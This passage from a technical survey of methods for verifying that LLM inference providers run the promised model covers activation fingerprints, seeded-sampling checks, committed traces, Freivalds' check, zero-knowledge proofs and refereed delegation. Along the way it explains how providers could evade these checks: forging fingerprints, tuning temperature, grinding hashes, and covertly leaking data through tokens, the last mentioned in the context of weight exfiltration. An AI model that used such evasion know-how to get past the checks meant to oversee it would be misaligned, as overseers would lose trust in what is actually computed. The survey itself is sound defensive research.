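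In the first version, a provider who could compute the label searched for a vector that produced it, without running any language model, and succeeded 99.9% of the time. Sun and colleagues therefore made the label also depend on a secret. A platform that connects users with providers gives the secret to the user and only an encoded form of it to the provider. Across five models of 13 to 70 billion parameters, the check then rejected between 3% and 4.4% of honest queries and accepted at most 2.4% of queries that one of six smaller models had answered. Error rates of 5% are too high to judge a provider on one query, but if the errors are independent, 30 queries bring both rates below one in 100,000.

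The secret becomes less secure as it is reused. A provider can train an adapter that converts a small model's activations into imitations of the large model's, and this attack passes half the time once the provider has collected roughly 400 to 800 prompts under one secret, depending on the model. A provider can also pose as a user, collect secrets with their encoded forms and learn to decode them, though this attack needed more than 200,000 pairs to work half the time. SVIP therefore changes the secret every 400 to 600 prompts and retrains the networks after 200,000 secrets. Retraining takes under 1.5 hours on one GPU. But because the vector depends only on the prompt, a provider could process the prompt with the large model, return a valid vector and let a small model write the reply.

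*LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a check on the reply that Inference.net, a company that rents out other people's GPUs, designed to work with unmodified serving software. For each token in the reply, the provider returns the most likely candidates and their log-probabilities, which serving engines can already report. With 20 candidates per position, the compressed record takes 25 to 31 bytes per reply token, three to four times as much as TOPLOC. The verifier picks ten positions in the reply at random and recomputes only those.

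It then compares the two sets of log-probabilities with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and converts it into a p-value. LOGIC accepts a provider whose p-value is at least 0.95. Honest providers can pass this threshold because both sides report log-probabilities for the same tokens at the same positions, so an honest provider's values nearly match and the p-value is close to 1. If the samples were independent, as in an ordinary test, the same threshold would reject 95% of honest providers. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, honest providers on two kinds of GPU got p-values above 0.999, while an FP8 version got about 0.15 and a 1-billion-parameter substitute about 0.006.

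Singh argues that LOGIC resists providers who switch to a model that needs less compute for decoding, and that TOPLOC misses them because it checks only prefill. The criticism of TOPLOC is mistaken, since TOPLOC also makes a fingerprint for every 32 new tokens. LOGIC catches a provider who sends the substitute's log-probabilities, but the provider can avoid this by computing the claimed model's log-probabilities after the text is finished.

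### A text can fit a model that didn't write it

Activation-DiFR is as vulnerable as TOPLOC to the forgery that INTELLECT-2's validators guarded against. In this forgery, a provider generates the reply with a small model, then runs one prefill pass of the agreed model over it to produce valid fingerprints. The forged fingerprints may match the verifier's better than honest ones would, because the forger and the verifier both run prefill, while an honest provider's activations come from decode.

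Karvonen and colleagues call activation fingerprints a proof of reconstructability rather than of generation authenticity. The fingerprints show that a forward pass of the agreed model over the text produces the given activations, and any text passes that test, including text a person typed.

How much this matters depends on how much the forger saves. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the forger saves nothing, because a cheater must still run the correct model. They are right about memory. If a provider compresses the weights because they don't fit on its GPUs, it gains little from a forgery that needs the full weights. Their argument is less convincing about computation. With prefill three to five times as fast as decode, the forger's extra pass takes between a fifth and a third of the GPU time of honest decoding. If the small model takes another tenth, the forger still saves more than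 half. Any improvement in prefill that reduces the GPU time for verification also reduces it for forgery.

The verifier could also check whether the model would plausibly write the text, as INTELLECT-2's validators did with token probabilities. The standard test is cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the reply, where p is the probability that the verifier's model gives to each chosen token. It needs no shared seed and works well in many tests, though it takes roughly five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect quantization. But a cheating provider can shift the average by changing the sampling temperature. On Qwen3-8B, the average was 0.38 for the honest model and 0.40 for 4-bit weights. Lowering the 4-bit model's temperature to 0.89 brought its average down to 0.37, and cross-entropy no longer flagged it. Many different texts have the expected average, so a provider has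 many ways to cheat and still pass.

### Sampling with a shared seed

Token-DiFR removes most of this room by fixing the randomness. Like TOPLOC v2, it regenerates the Gumbel noise that most serving engines, including vLLM, add to the logits when they sample (the Gumbel-Max trick). The noise for token i is a random number gᵢ, for example −ln(−ln u) with u drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and the engine picks the token with the highest total

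zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the token's logit and T the temperature. The verifier adds the same noise, scaled by T, to its own logits from a prefill pass and sees which token should have won. If the verifier's winner is t̂ and the provider reported t\*, the Token-DiFR score is

δ = z(t̂) − z(t\*),

with both totals taken from the verifier's calculation. The score is 0 when the tokens agree, and otherwise measures how far the reported token fell short.

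Suppose a model continues the sentence "The cat sat on the" with a vocabulary of three words, at temperature 1. The verifier's numbers are:

| | mat | rug | sofa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Gumbel noise from the seed | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Total | 2.6 | 2.4 | −0.2 |

The winner is "mat". An honest provider on another GPU might get logits of 1.99 for "mat" and 1.51 for "rug". Its totals are 2.59 and 2.41, so it also picks "mat" and scores 0. A provider with compressed weights might get 1.7 and 1.6, for totals of 2.3 and 2.5. It picks "rug" and scores 2.6 − 2.4 = 0.2. A provider that ignored the seed and reported "sofa" would score 2.8.

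Cross-entropy would have missed the problem with "rug". The model gives that word a probability of 34%, so it is an ordinary continuation, but sampling with this seed should have produced a different word.

Honest machines can pick different tokens when two totals nearly tie. If the sampling noise had been 0.40 for "mat" and 0.89 for "rug", the verifier's totals would have been 2.40 and 2.39, and the honest provider's 2.39 and 2.40. The provider would have picked "rug" and scored 0.01. A likelihood version of the score treats the noise in the logits as normally distributed with a standard deviation σ and computes the probability that this noise alone closed the gap. With σ = 0.08, the probability is 45% for a gap of 0.01 and 0.6% for a gap of 0.2. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) concurrently introduced the same idea to limit how much information a provider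 can covertly pass through tokens the verifier accepts.

Engines also filter the vocabulary before sampling. In these tests they kept only the 50 most likely tokens (top-k), then narrowed those to the most likely ones that together account for 95% of the probability (top-p). If the verifier's filter excludes the reported token, the score is infinite, and the verifier replaces it with a fixed maximum.

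### What the seed reveals

On the two 8-billion-parameter models, about 99% of tokens matched between honest providers and the verifier. Where they differed, there were typically only two or three possible alternatives. With 4-bit weights, 92% still matched, and with a wrong seed, 76% to 79% did, because at most positions one token is so likely that the noise doesn't change which token is chosen. A matching token is no evidence of cheating, so Token-DiFR needs many more tokens than a comparison of activations. The table gives the strict AUC on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the number of tokens in brackets.

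| Change | Activation-DiFR | Token-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.985 (2), 1.000 (4) | 0.977 (300), 1.000 (1,000) |
| FP8 KV cache | 0.929 (8), 0.998 (16) | 0.930 (3,000), 1.000 (10,000) |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.507 (16) | 0.498 (10,000) |
| Wrong seed | 0.506 (16) | 0.998 (100) |

The paper reports that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, at an ordinary AUC of 0.9993. A verifier that can falsely accuse at most 1% of honest batches should plan for closer to 1,000 tokens. Each batch mixes tokens from many replies. A single reply of the same length may be weaker evidence because its tokens depend on one another, and a verdict on 10,000 mixed tokens gives little information about any one reply.

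Lowering the sampling temperature defeated the cross-entropy check but not Token-DiFR. It raised the average Token-DiFR score of the 4-bit Qwen3-8B slightly, from 0.05 to 0.06, while honest runs stayed below 0.005. The score rose because a lower temperature changes which token is selected under the fixed noise, which creates additional mismatches.

On the mixture-of-experts model, Token-DiFR missed the shift from temperature 1.0 to 1.1 even with 10,000 tokens, while cross-entropy detected it. Token-DiFR also missed a simulated bug in which the sampler chose at random between the two likeliest tokens 1% of the time. Setting all but the most extreme 0.01% of scores to zero before averaging raised the strict AUC for the bug to 1.0 at 10,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several such detectors in parallel, since a score that suits rare, large errors is worse at finding small,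 constant ones. Each detector adds its own chance of a false rejection, so the verifier has to set the thresholds jointly.

The method requires the provider to reveal its sampling procedure and let customers choose a seed for each request, as vLLM does. Hugging Face's software samples differently, by drawing one random number and finding where it falls in the cumulative probabilities, so it needs its own version of the score. To check speculative decoding, where a small draft model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them, the provider would also have to record whether it accepted, replaced or added each token, and the verifier would have to run both models. Karvonen and colleagues sketch this extension but did not test it, so their tests leave out a technique that speeds up serving by two or three times. The verifier also needs the model's weights, and in their ICML 2026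 abstract Karvonen and colleagues describe Token-DiFR as a method for open-weight models.

### VeriLLM's cross-check

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defends against the same forgery in a network of machines run by strangers. The network splits a model into segments of consecutive layers and runs each segment on a different machine. A scheduler passes the activations from one segment to the next and keeps signed commitments to them. Verifiers later recompute each segment in prefill and check that the activations match within a tolerance. In a token-state cross-check, the verifier of the last segment also computes the logits from its recomputed activations and requires the highest-scoring token to equal the published one. If a small model wrote the text, the large model should often prefer a different token.

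The rule picks the token with the highest logit, so it fits greedy decoding. For random sampling, Wang and colleagues assume that the verifier can repeat the draw with the same seed, as in Token-DiFR. The formal rule also covers only the final token of the reply, which is often the end-of-text marker. The large model would predict that marker after almost any complete answer, so a useful check has to include many positions.

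The number of positions to check depends on how well the forger imitates the model. If a wrong model errs at a share α of positions, checking n ≥ (1/α) · ln(1/δ) of them lets it pass with a probability of at most δ. Wang and colleagues use this formula for sampled activations, but it applies to tokens as well. The 4-bit models in the DiFR tests produced a different token at about 7% of positions, so catching one with 99.9% probability would take 99 positions. Honest machines differed at about 1% of positions in those tests, so a rule requiring every token to match would reject an honest provider 63% of the time over 99 positions. These rates come from seeded sampling at temperature 1 and would change under greedy decoding, but a token check needs a tolerance there too. Token-DiFR's graded score provides one.

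VeriLLM has a second defence that does not depend on matching tokens. Each new token passes through the scheduler before the next step begins, so no machine can secretly replace the text afterwards. This works because the model is split among several parties, whereas a provider that runs the whole model alone can change the text until it publishes the reply.

Wang and colleagues put the overhead of verification at about 1% of inference. In their timing of a 7-billion-parameter model, with a 512-token prompt and a 128-token reply, inference took 1,278 milliseconds and the verifiers' parallel prefill took 33, or 2.6%. These are delays for single requests. Decoding is more efficient on a busy server, so verification would take a larger share of GPU time there. The public ledger adds about 0.32 cents per task. At three dollars per million tokens, that is the price of over 1,000 tokens, or eight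 128-token replies, so the fee would be large relative to the price of a short reply and small relative to that of a long one.

Comparisons between an NVIDIA RTX 5090 and an Apple M4 set the tolerance for activations. With the chosen thresholds, the check caught 99.85% of attacks and rejected 1.9% of honest runs. That rejection rate is high for a network that takes money from machines that fail, and Wang and colleagues let a provider appeal to a larger group of verifiers.

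### Which machines count as honest

A verifier who accepts several kinds of machine has to set its threshold above the scores of the noisiest one. For the two smaller DiFR models this made almost no difference, because all five honest set-ups gave similar scores. For Qwen3-30B-A3B it made a large one, as Token-DiFR scores against the H200 reference show:

| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Matching tokens | Mean score | 99th percentile | Excluded by filters |
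|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: H200, vLLM | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01% |
| Honest: A100, vLLM | 97% | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.11% |
| Honest: H200, Hugging Face | 95% | 0.06 | 2.26 | 0.24% |
| FP8 KV cache, H200 | 96% | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.40% |
| 4-bit weights, H200 | 93% | 0.05 | 1.35 | 1.14% |

An honest run on an A100 has the same mean score as a run on an H200 with a compressed cache. An honest run with Hugging Face software on the verifier's type of GPU deviates more than the compressed-cache run, and by mean score it deviates even more than a run with 4-bit weights. Karvonen and colleagues could not tell whether the mixture-of-experts design or the software is responsible.

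The 4-bit model remained detectable in every pool, possibly in part because the verifier's filters exclude 1.14% of its tokens, nearly five times the share for Hugging Face (last column). The compressed cache's exclusion rate has no such margin over Hugging Face's. When the H200 reference was the only honest baseline, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect both the compressed cache and the temperature shift. Adding the other vLLM set-ups to the pool hid the temperature shift, and then adding the Hugging Face runs made the compressed cache hard to detect as well.

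Calibrating on a wide pool of machines gives the most room to cheat to providers whose honest scores would be lowest. A provider whose H200 would score almost 0 if run honestly can compress its cache and still look no worse on average than an honest A100. The verifier could prevent this by calibrating separately for each kind of machine, but then it has to know which kind the provider uses, and a cheater with an H200 could claim to have an A100.

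Karvonen and colleagues left Hugging Face out of their main results because they considered a deviation as large as that caused by FP8 cache compression too large to call noise. They acknowledge that users must judge whether such a difference is acceptable. With this narrower pool, an honest provider that serves this model with Hugging Face's software risks being flagged.

They also suggest a simpler procedure for practical use. The verifier keeps one reference implementation, perturbs it, for instance by compressing the cache to FP8 or raising the temperature to 1.1, and flags only providers who deviate more than the perturbed version does. The verifier then doesn't need every kind of GPU, but it explicitly accepts deviations up to that size, so a provider may compress its cache to FP8 without penalty.

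### Five public services

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used Token-DiFR to audit five companies that publicly offered Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each company the same 2,000 prompts and asked for greedy decoding, which needs no shared seed because it always picks the token with the highest logit. They replayed about 500,000 reply tokens per company on their own bf16 reference. At a few dollars per million tokens, this costs a dollar or two per company. For comparison, they also scored their own runs with bf16, FP8 weights, an FP8 cache and 4-bit weights.

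Groq's score fell between those of the bf16 and FP8-cache runs, in line with the near-bf16 service it advertised. Silicon Flow, which advertised FP8, scored close to the FP8 run. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older template for formatting conversations, with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence. Karvonen and colleagues did not try to separate the effect of these differences from other causes, and they treat a high score as a sign of a different specification, not of a worse model.

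The audit can catch a service that accidentally departs from its description. But a provider who wants to cheat could recognise greedy requests, which few ordinary users send, and run the full model only for those. Auditing the rest of the traffic requires providers to accept a customer's seed and sample in a way the customer can reproduce.

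## Committing to the whole computation and opening random parts

The fingerprints described so far record the end of the computation, and a verifier must run the whole model to check them. A provider can instead commit to every intermediate value, much as the console does in VeriSplit, and the verifier can check a few places at random. The full list of these values is called the trace. The provider opens a position in the trace by sending its value with a proof that the value belongs to the commitment. The verifier then tests whether each opened value follows from the opened values that produced it.

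Opening random parts of a committed trace takes far less computation than proving every step. It can also catch an early error that shrinks below a fingerprint's tolerance by the last layer, because the trace records the error at full size where it arose. But the verifier learns nothing about the parts it doesn't open.

### Commit first, challenge second

The provider has to commit before it learns which parts the verifier will check. If it knew the verifier would check layers 3 and 17, it could compute those two correctly and invent the rest.

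Suppose a model has 32 layers and the provider computes one of them wrongly. A verifier who checks one random layer finds it with a probability of 1/32, or 3.1%. Checking four layers raises this to 12.5%, and checking eight raises it to 25%. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, give the general formula. If b of M layers are wrong and the verifier checks s different ones, it finds at least one wrong layer with probability

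1 − C(M − b, s) / C(M, s),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 32 layers this gives:

| Wrong layers | 1 check | 4 checks | 8 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 23.8% | 44.4% |
| 8 | 25% | 70.5% | 93.0% |
| 16 | 50% | 94.9% | 99.9% |

Skipping one layer saves only about 3% of the computation, so a provider who cheats to save money has to cheat in many layers. That makes them much easier to catch than a provider who wants to change the model's behaviour, who may need to cheat in only one.

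Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so an error in one layer usually changes the outputs of the later ones. If the provider skips layer 10, the outputs of layers 11 to 32 all differ from those of an honest run. A verifier who has run the whole model can detect this by comparing outputs at any later layer. A verifier who opens only a few layers must open layer 10 to catch it, because the check only tests whether a layer's output follows from its input. Layer 20, for example, passes because it correctly processed the wrong numbers it received.

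A provider that wants only one layer to fail the check must actually compute every later layer from that layer's false output. If it takes an honest trace and replaces only the output of layer 10 with invented numbers, layer 10 fails because its output doesn't follow from its input, and layer 11 fails because its output doesn't follow from its new input.

The random choice must also come from outside the provider. Many protocols save a round of messages by deriving the choice from a hash of the commitment. A cheating provider can then commit, see which layers the hash selects, alter an invented value and commit again until the hash selects no wrong layers. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2. With 16 wrong layers and eight checks, about one attempt in 800 succeeds, so the search takes about ten seconds at that speed.

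They therefore want either the auditor to send a fresh random number after recording the commitment, or both sides to use a public source of randomness at a time fixed in advance. The auditor must accept only one commitment per request, because a provider that could register many would keep whichever one the draw favoured. A provider might also refuse to answer after an unfavourable draw, so the rules must set a penalty for refusing.

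### A random path through the network

In the protocol proposed by Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the verifier needs only the model's architecture and a commitment to its weights. The provider commits to all the activations of a run and sends this commitment with its answer. The verifier then picks one output value at random. That value should equal

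aⱼ = φ(w₁ⱼa₁ + w₂ⱼa₂ + … + wₙⱼaₙ),

where a₁ to aₙ are the activations that feed into it, the w's are the weights and φ is a non-linear function. The provider opens all these numbers and the verifier redoes the sum. The verifier next picks one of the inputs at random and checks it in the same way, and so on until it reaches the prompt, which it already knows.

Checking a path works better than checking isolated values. In Anchuri and colleagues' experiments, differences between models appeared mainly in late layers, so a check at a random early position would usually pass even if the model were wrong. A path goes through every layer and links the answer to the actual prompt.

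For Llama-2-7B on one RTX 3090 graphics card, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.4 milliseconds. The cryptographic system zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the same model on that machine and 2.4 seconds to verify it. The path protocol sends about 3.4 MB of data, compared with 183 kB for zkLLM, and about half of the 3.4 MB is weights. The openings reveal these weights and activations, so the protocol in its present form does not suit a closed model.

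The guarantee depends on trace separation, Anchuri and colleagues' empirical claim that two models that behave differently on a prompt also have clearly different activations. If this claim holds, and a random path usually meets a difference, the verifier can detect a provider who runs another model and commits to that model's true trace. To test the claim, Anchuri and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, whose weights differ by about 5%. On 25 text sequences, the average difference in activations rose from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last.

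But that measure applies the correct weights to both models' activations and compares the results, so it includes errors inherited from earlier layers. The verifier instead applies the correct weights only to the provider's activations and compares the result with the provider's own next value. After one skipped layer, all the later layers would differ by that measure but still pass the verifier's check. A substitute with different weights in every layer should fail somewhere, but the reported differences don't show by how much, which matters because the verifier has to allow for rounding.

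A provider can also forge a trace. In one attack on a toy network with three layers, the attacker worked backwards from a false output to find activations that would produce it. None of 120 forgeries came within 0.001 of the true activations in every layer, but about 12% came within 0.01 and 73% within 0.1, so a loose tolerance would have let most of them through. In the worst case, the provider alters a single value in a layer of N values, and one path finds it with probability at most 1/N. For a layer of 4,096 values, a 1% chance of detection would take about 41 paths and 140 MB. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating in language models as an open problem.

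### Recomputing single entries within a tolerance

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) assumes a verifier who has the weights but no GPU. The provider commits to the output activations of every block of the model. It encodes each table of activations as a polynomial in several variables, reduces the polynomial to a single point on an elliptic curve, and joins these points in a tree. The verifier receives only the root, selects some layers and asks for k random entries in each.

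For each entry, the provider opens the value and sends a polynomial that describes all the inputs to it. The verifier checks this polynomial against the commitment at one random point, where a false polynomial would almost certainly give a different value. It then recomputes the entry from the inputs and weights, and accepts the opened value if it is within a tolerance of the result.

On Llama-2-13B this added 98.6 milliseconds, or 0.97%, to a 10.2-second inference, and verification took 12 milliseconds. The verifier also stores 80.6 MB of public parameters. These come from a trusted setup, in which someone generates secret numbers and must then destroy them. Anyone who kept the secret numbers could open a commitment to false values.

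Suppose the verifier selects a particular bad layer with probability p, and a share ρ of that layer's entries is wrong by more than the tolerance. Baser and colleagues prove that the verifier catches the provider with a probability of at least

p × (1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ),

apart from a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography. With p = 1/4 and k = 20, this gives 22% if a tenth of the entries are wrong and 4.6% if one in a hundred is. A layer whose entries all stay within the tolerance passes every time.

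Some layers affect the answer more than others, so Baser and colleagues rank layers by a statistic of their weights that predicts how strongly errors there will change the output. A provider who knows the ranking can cheat in the low-ranked layers. When the verifier always chose layers by the ranking, it missed every attack by such a provider, although only 4% of the attacks changed the output. When it chose layers at random, it missed 20% of the attacks, and 11% both went undetected and changed the output. Which mix of ranked and random selection is better depends on whether the verifier wants to catch every departure from the agreed model or only those that change the answer.

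Across their tests, Baser and colleagues detected 96% of attacks, while TOPLOC detected 83%. TOPLOC records only the last layer's largest activations, and many of the attacks were designed to leave those nearly unchanged. For 4-bit weights passed off as 16-bit ones, the detection rates were 90% and 62%. These rates cover only the attacks tested, and a provider who adapts to the verifier's tolerance could evade detection more often.

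### Freivalds' check

Opening a few entries can miss an error in the others. A method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 tests all the entries of a matrix product at once, without recomputing the product. If the provider claims that C = AB, the verifier picks a random vector r and tests whether

C r = A (B r).

Suppose A = (1 2 | 3 4) and B = (5 6 | 7 8), where the bar separates the rows. The correct product is (19 22 | 43 50), but the provider returns C = (19 22 | 43 51). The verifier picks r = (1, 1). Multiplying B by r gives (11, 15), and multiplying A by the result gives (41, 93). Multiplying C by r gives (41, 94) instead, so C is wrong.

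With r = (1, 0), both sides would have been (19, 43) and the verifier would have missed the error. If each entry of r is 0 or 1 at random, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2, and checking with 20 independent vectors reduces this to less than one in a million. The verifier must keep the vector secret until the provider has committed to C. A provider who knew that r was (1, 1) could return the wrong matrix (18 23 | 43 50), which would pass because its rows have the right sums.

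The check uses three matrix-vector products. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, that takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion to recompute the matrix product. The check doesn't save work for two-by-two matrices, where it takes 12 multiplications instead of 8.

A verifier could use this to check a whole layer's matrix products, but it would need the layer's full inputs and outputs, which are far larger than a fingerprint. It would also need the weights, because, as Lim and Yong note, a commitment to secret weights doesn't let anyone multiply them by a vector.

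Freivalds' original check requires exact arithmetic, so earlier systems converted the model to integers. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, use a floating-point version on a server whose GPU they don't trust. Their verifier is a trusted execution environment, a part of the server's CPU that the hardware protects from other software, including the operating system. It draws the entries of r from a normal distribution and accepts the product if no entry of C r − A (B r) exceeds a tolerance ε in size. Let σ be the length of the largest row of the error C − AB. A wrong product then passes with a probability of at most

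2Φ(ε/σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The error in the example above has σ = 1. With ε = 0.1, it would pass one test with a probability of at most 8%, and ten independent tests with about one in 100 billion. For smaller errors the bound is much weaker. An error with σ equal to the tolerance could pass ten tests 2% of the time, and one half that size could pass 63% of the time.

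Chen and colleagues use ten vectors and set the tolerance at twice the largest discrepancy they saw in honest runs. Attention also involves exponentials, which Freivalds' method doesn't cover. Because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, they can check a whole row with one logarithm. On Qwen3-14B, the checks were 11 to 20 times faster than recomputation. The checks caught every injected fault in 1,000 trials of each check and rejected none of 1,000 clean runs. Each fault changed a value by at least 0.01, so these trials don't show how well the checks find the smaller errors that mild compression might cause.

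### Proving only the sampled pieces

A verifier without the weights can ask for a cryptographic proof of each sampled piece. Lim and Yong divide the model into chunks and have the provider commit to the activations at every boundary between them. The provider then proves the chunks that the verifier randomly selects, along with the first and last, which connect the trace to the prompt and the answer. The verifier can later demand proofs of more chunks, or of all of them, under the same commitments.

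This method was run once on Llama-2-70B, on a machine with 2 TB of memory. The model was split into 163 chunks, and the prover proved the first, the last and three chosen at random from the other 161. Proving took 1,259 seconds, and the verifier checked the 4.3 MiB proof in 46 seconds without the weights. If one of those 161 chunks had been wrong, the check would have had a 3/161 chance, or 1.9%, of catching it. Drawing 20 random chunks would raise this to 12.4% but require much more computation.

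Most of the proving time goes to the weights rather than the text, so the provider can save time by proving several requests together. With the small model TinyLlama, one proof for twelve requests took 182 seconds, while twelve separate proofs would take 6.5 times as long. But all twelve requests then share one random draw of chunks to check, so if the draw misses an incorrect chunk, the error goes undetected for every request.

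The proof covers an integer version of the model, whose most likely token matched the floating-point original's at about 85% of positions. Lim and Yong therefore say that the proof doesn't show that an earlier floating-point run took place. Their prototype doesn't completely hide the weights, and it uses test parameters that a real service would have to replace.

Song's FlashProve-Next is designed for closed models served in ordinary floating point. The provider publishes a commitment, called model\_id, to the weights, their number formats, the hidden prompts, the sampling rule and the rounding error allowed for each operation. While the model runs, the software saves the values at the boundaries between operations. Afterwards the provider commits to these values and proves a random sample of operations, weighted toward those that take more compute. The proof recomputes each sampled operation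 from its committed inputs and compares the result with the committed output, so rounding errors don't build up from one layer to the next.

The verifier needs only model\_id, the request, the reply and the proof, and the proof is meant to keep everything else secret. Song reports that proving a reply from a 0.6-billion-parameter model takes 450 seconds of GPU time, and that checking an 8 MiB proof takes about 10 milliseconds on a CPU. The zero-knowledge argument for this faster version of the prover is still incomplete.

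The provider can derive the random choice from its own commitment here because the sample is large enough that repeated attempts are very unlikely to succeed. By default, the proof has to catch a provider only if at least half of the computational work is wrong. Each draw misses the wrong part with a probability of at most 1/2, so 105 draws all miss it with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, the provider would succeed with a probability of only about 2⁻⁴¹. Song applies this to three separate pools, which makes 315 samples. If an outside party supplies the randomness, 153 samples are enough for a weaker guarantee of about one in a million.

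The same default lets a provider skip just under half of the computation every time without failing the check. Lowering the threshold to a tenth takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work. Song argues that the usual ways of saving money far exceed the default threshold, since sending a request to a cheaper model makes nearly all of the computation wrong.

FlashProve-Next also checks a sample of the generated tokens against the committed sampling rule. This guards against a forgery in which a small model writes the reply and the agreed model then processes it. Checking the layers alone would miss it because the trace is correct in every layer.

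### What a weight commitment proves

All four designs compare the computation with a particular set of weights. In TensorCommitments the verifier has these weights. In the other three, it has a commitment to them, and a successful check is evidence that the provider used the committed weights in the places sampled. As Lim and Yong write, a commitment binds "particular weights, not a marketing name", and a successful check doesn't show whether those weights are any good or where they came from.

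A provider could therefore commit to a compressed or retrained model, give it the name of the model that an evaluator tested, and pass every check by running the committed model correctly. Anchuri and colleagues assume somebody computed the commitment correctly when training ended. Lim and Yong want an outside check on the model's identity whenever the provider registers its own weights.

To connect the served model to the tested one, the evaluator has to record the commitment along with the test results. An evaluator who has the weights can compute the commitment from them. An evaluator who can only query the company's servers can request proofs for the test replies and record the commitment they refer to. Users then check for the same commitment in the proofs they receive. If the company updates the model, the commitment changes and the old evaluation no longer covers the served model.

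The commitment also has to include everything else that affects the model's behaviour, because a provider that commits only to the weights can still change the system prompt, the sampling rule or the software that splits text into tokens. Song includes the hidden prompts and sampling rule in model\_id for this reason. Lim and Yong leave such settings to a separate registry, which their prototype does not yet provide.

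## Settling a dispute by finding the first step that differs

Random openings of a committed trace can miss a single wrong layer. If someone else reruns the whole job, any error that changes the answer will make the two answers conflict. In refereed delegation, a referee with little computing power decides between them by redoing only the first step where the two runs differ.

According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), the idea of a weak judge facing several powerful parties, one of them honest, dates to 1988 work by Uriel Feige and colleagues. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum made it work for ordinary programs in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011). They tested their prototype, Quin, which checks Windows executables, on commercial cloud servers. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), also contains a one-round protocol for a class of highly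 parallel computations, but the systems built for neural networks follow the step-by-step search protocol. *Refereed Learning* reports that one of the 2013 protocols is now in commercial use, in an application where the providers compete.

### Why one honest party is enough

The job is a sequence of states S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ, where a fixed rule computes each state from the previous one, Sᵢ = F(Sᵢ₋₁). A state holds everything that later steps need, such as the weights and any activations still in use. If providers A and B start from the same S₀ but report different final states, there must be a step that they enter with the same state and leave with different ones.

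The referee finds such a step by halving. It tracks a left position, where A and B sent the same hash, and a right position, where their hashes differ. These start at 0 and n. In each round, the referee asks both providers for the hash of the state halfway between. The midpoint becomes the new left position if the hashes match and the new right position otherwise. When the two positions are one step apart, a provider sends the full state at the left position. The referee checks it against the agreed hash, applies F once and compares the result with the two claims.

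Suppose that B is honest and A is not. Every hash B sends is then the hash of a true state. A sent the same hash as B at the left position, and nobody can feasibly find another state with that hash, so the state the referee receives there is the true one, whoever sends it. Applying F to it gives the next true state, which matches B's claim but not A's, so A loses.

A's behavior during the search doesn't change the outcome. False hashes only change the step at which the search ends, and a provider that stops answering loses when its time runs out. With more than two providers, the referee settles disputes in pairs. An honest provider never loses one, so its answer survives.

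The argument holds only if F gives the same result for the same input on every machine. Ordinary floating-point inference doesn't guarantee this, so an honest B could still lose.

The argument also requires at least one honest provider. Suppose that both providers skip layer 3 of a model and that A also miscomputes layer 20. Their states after layer 3 are wrong but identical, so the search ends at layer 20, where the referee correctly rules against A. The referee then accepts B's answer, even though B skipped layer 3. If both providers cheat in the same way, their answers agree and no dispute begins.

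### Trading rounds for data

For example, a forward pass might have 4,096 operators, each one operation on whole matrices, such as a matrix product. If provider A gets operator 2,748 wrong and provider B is honest, repeatedly halving the range of operators finds the error in 12 rounds, since 4,096 = 2¹². The providers agree on the state after operator 2,048, disagree after 3,072, agree after 2,560 and disagree after 2,816. In the twelfth round they agree after operator 2,747, and an earlier round showed that they disagree after 2,748, so operator 2,748 is the first step that differs.

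The referee can also ask for several hashes at once. If it splits the interval into eight parts, each provider sends seven hashes per round, and the search takes four rounds because 4,096 = 8⁴:

| Round | Last state agreed | First state disputed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,560 | 3,072 |
| 2 | 2,688 | 2,752 |
| 3 | 2,744 | 2,752 |
| 4 | 2,747 | 2,748 |

With 32-byte hashes, each provider sends 384 bytes over 12 rounds of halving, or 896 bytes over four rounds of eight-way splits. Sending all 4,096 hashes at once takes 131 KB and a single round. The single round is best between computers that exchange messages directly, since 131 KB is trivial to send. On a public ledger, each byte costs money and each round can take minutes or hours, so an intermediate option such as eight-way splits makes more sense.

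### Verde's search for the training step

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapt this search to neural networks in *Verde*. Most of them work at Gensyn, a start-up that wants to spread machine learning across many people's computers. The protocol of Canetti and colleagues suits programs that run one instruction at a time on a CPU. But a neural network's state can take up many gigabytes, and each step runs in parallel on a GPU, so Verde narrows the dispute in two phases, with larger steps in the first.

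Verde's main example is training. The state is made up of the weights and the optimizer state, the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for every weight. Each step has a forward pass, a backward pass that works out how to change the weights, and the update itself.

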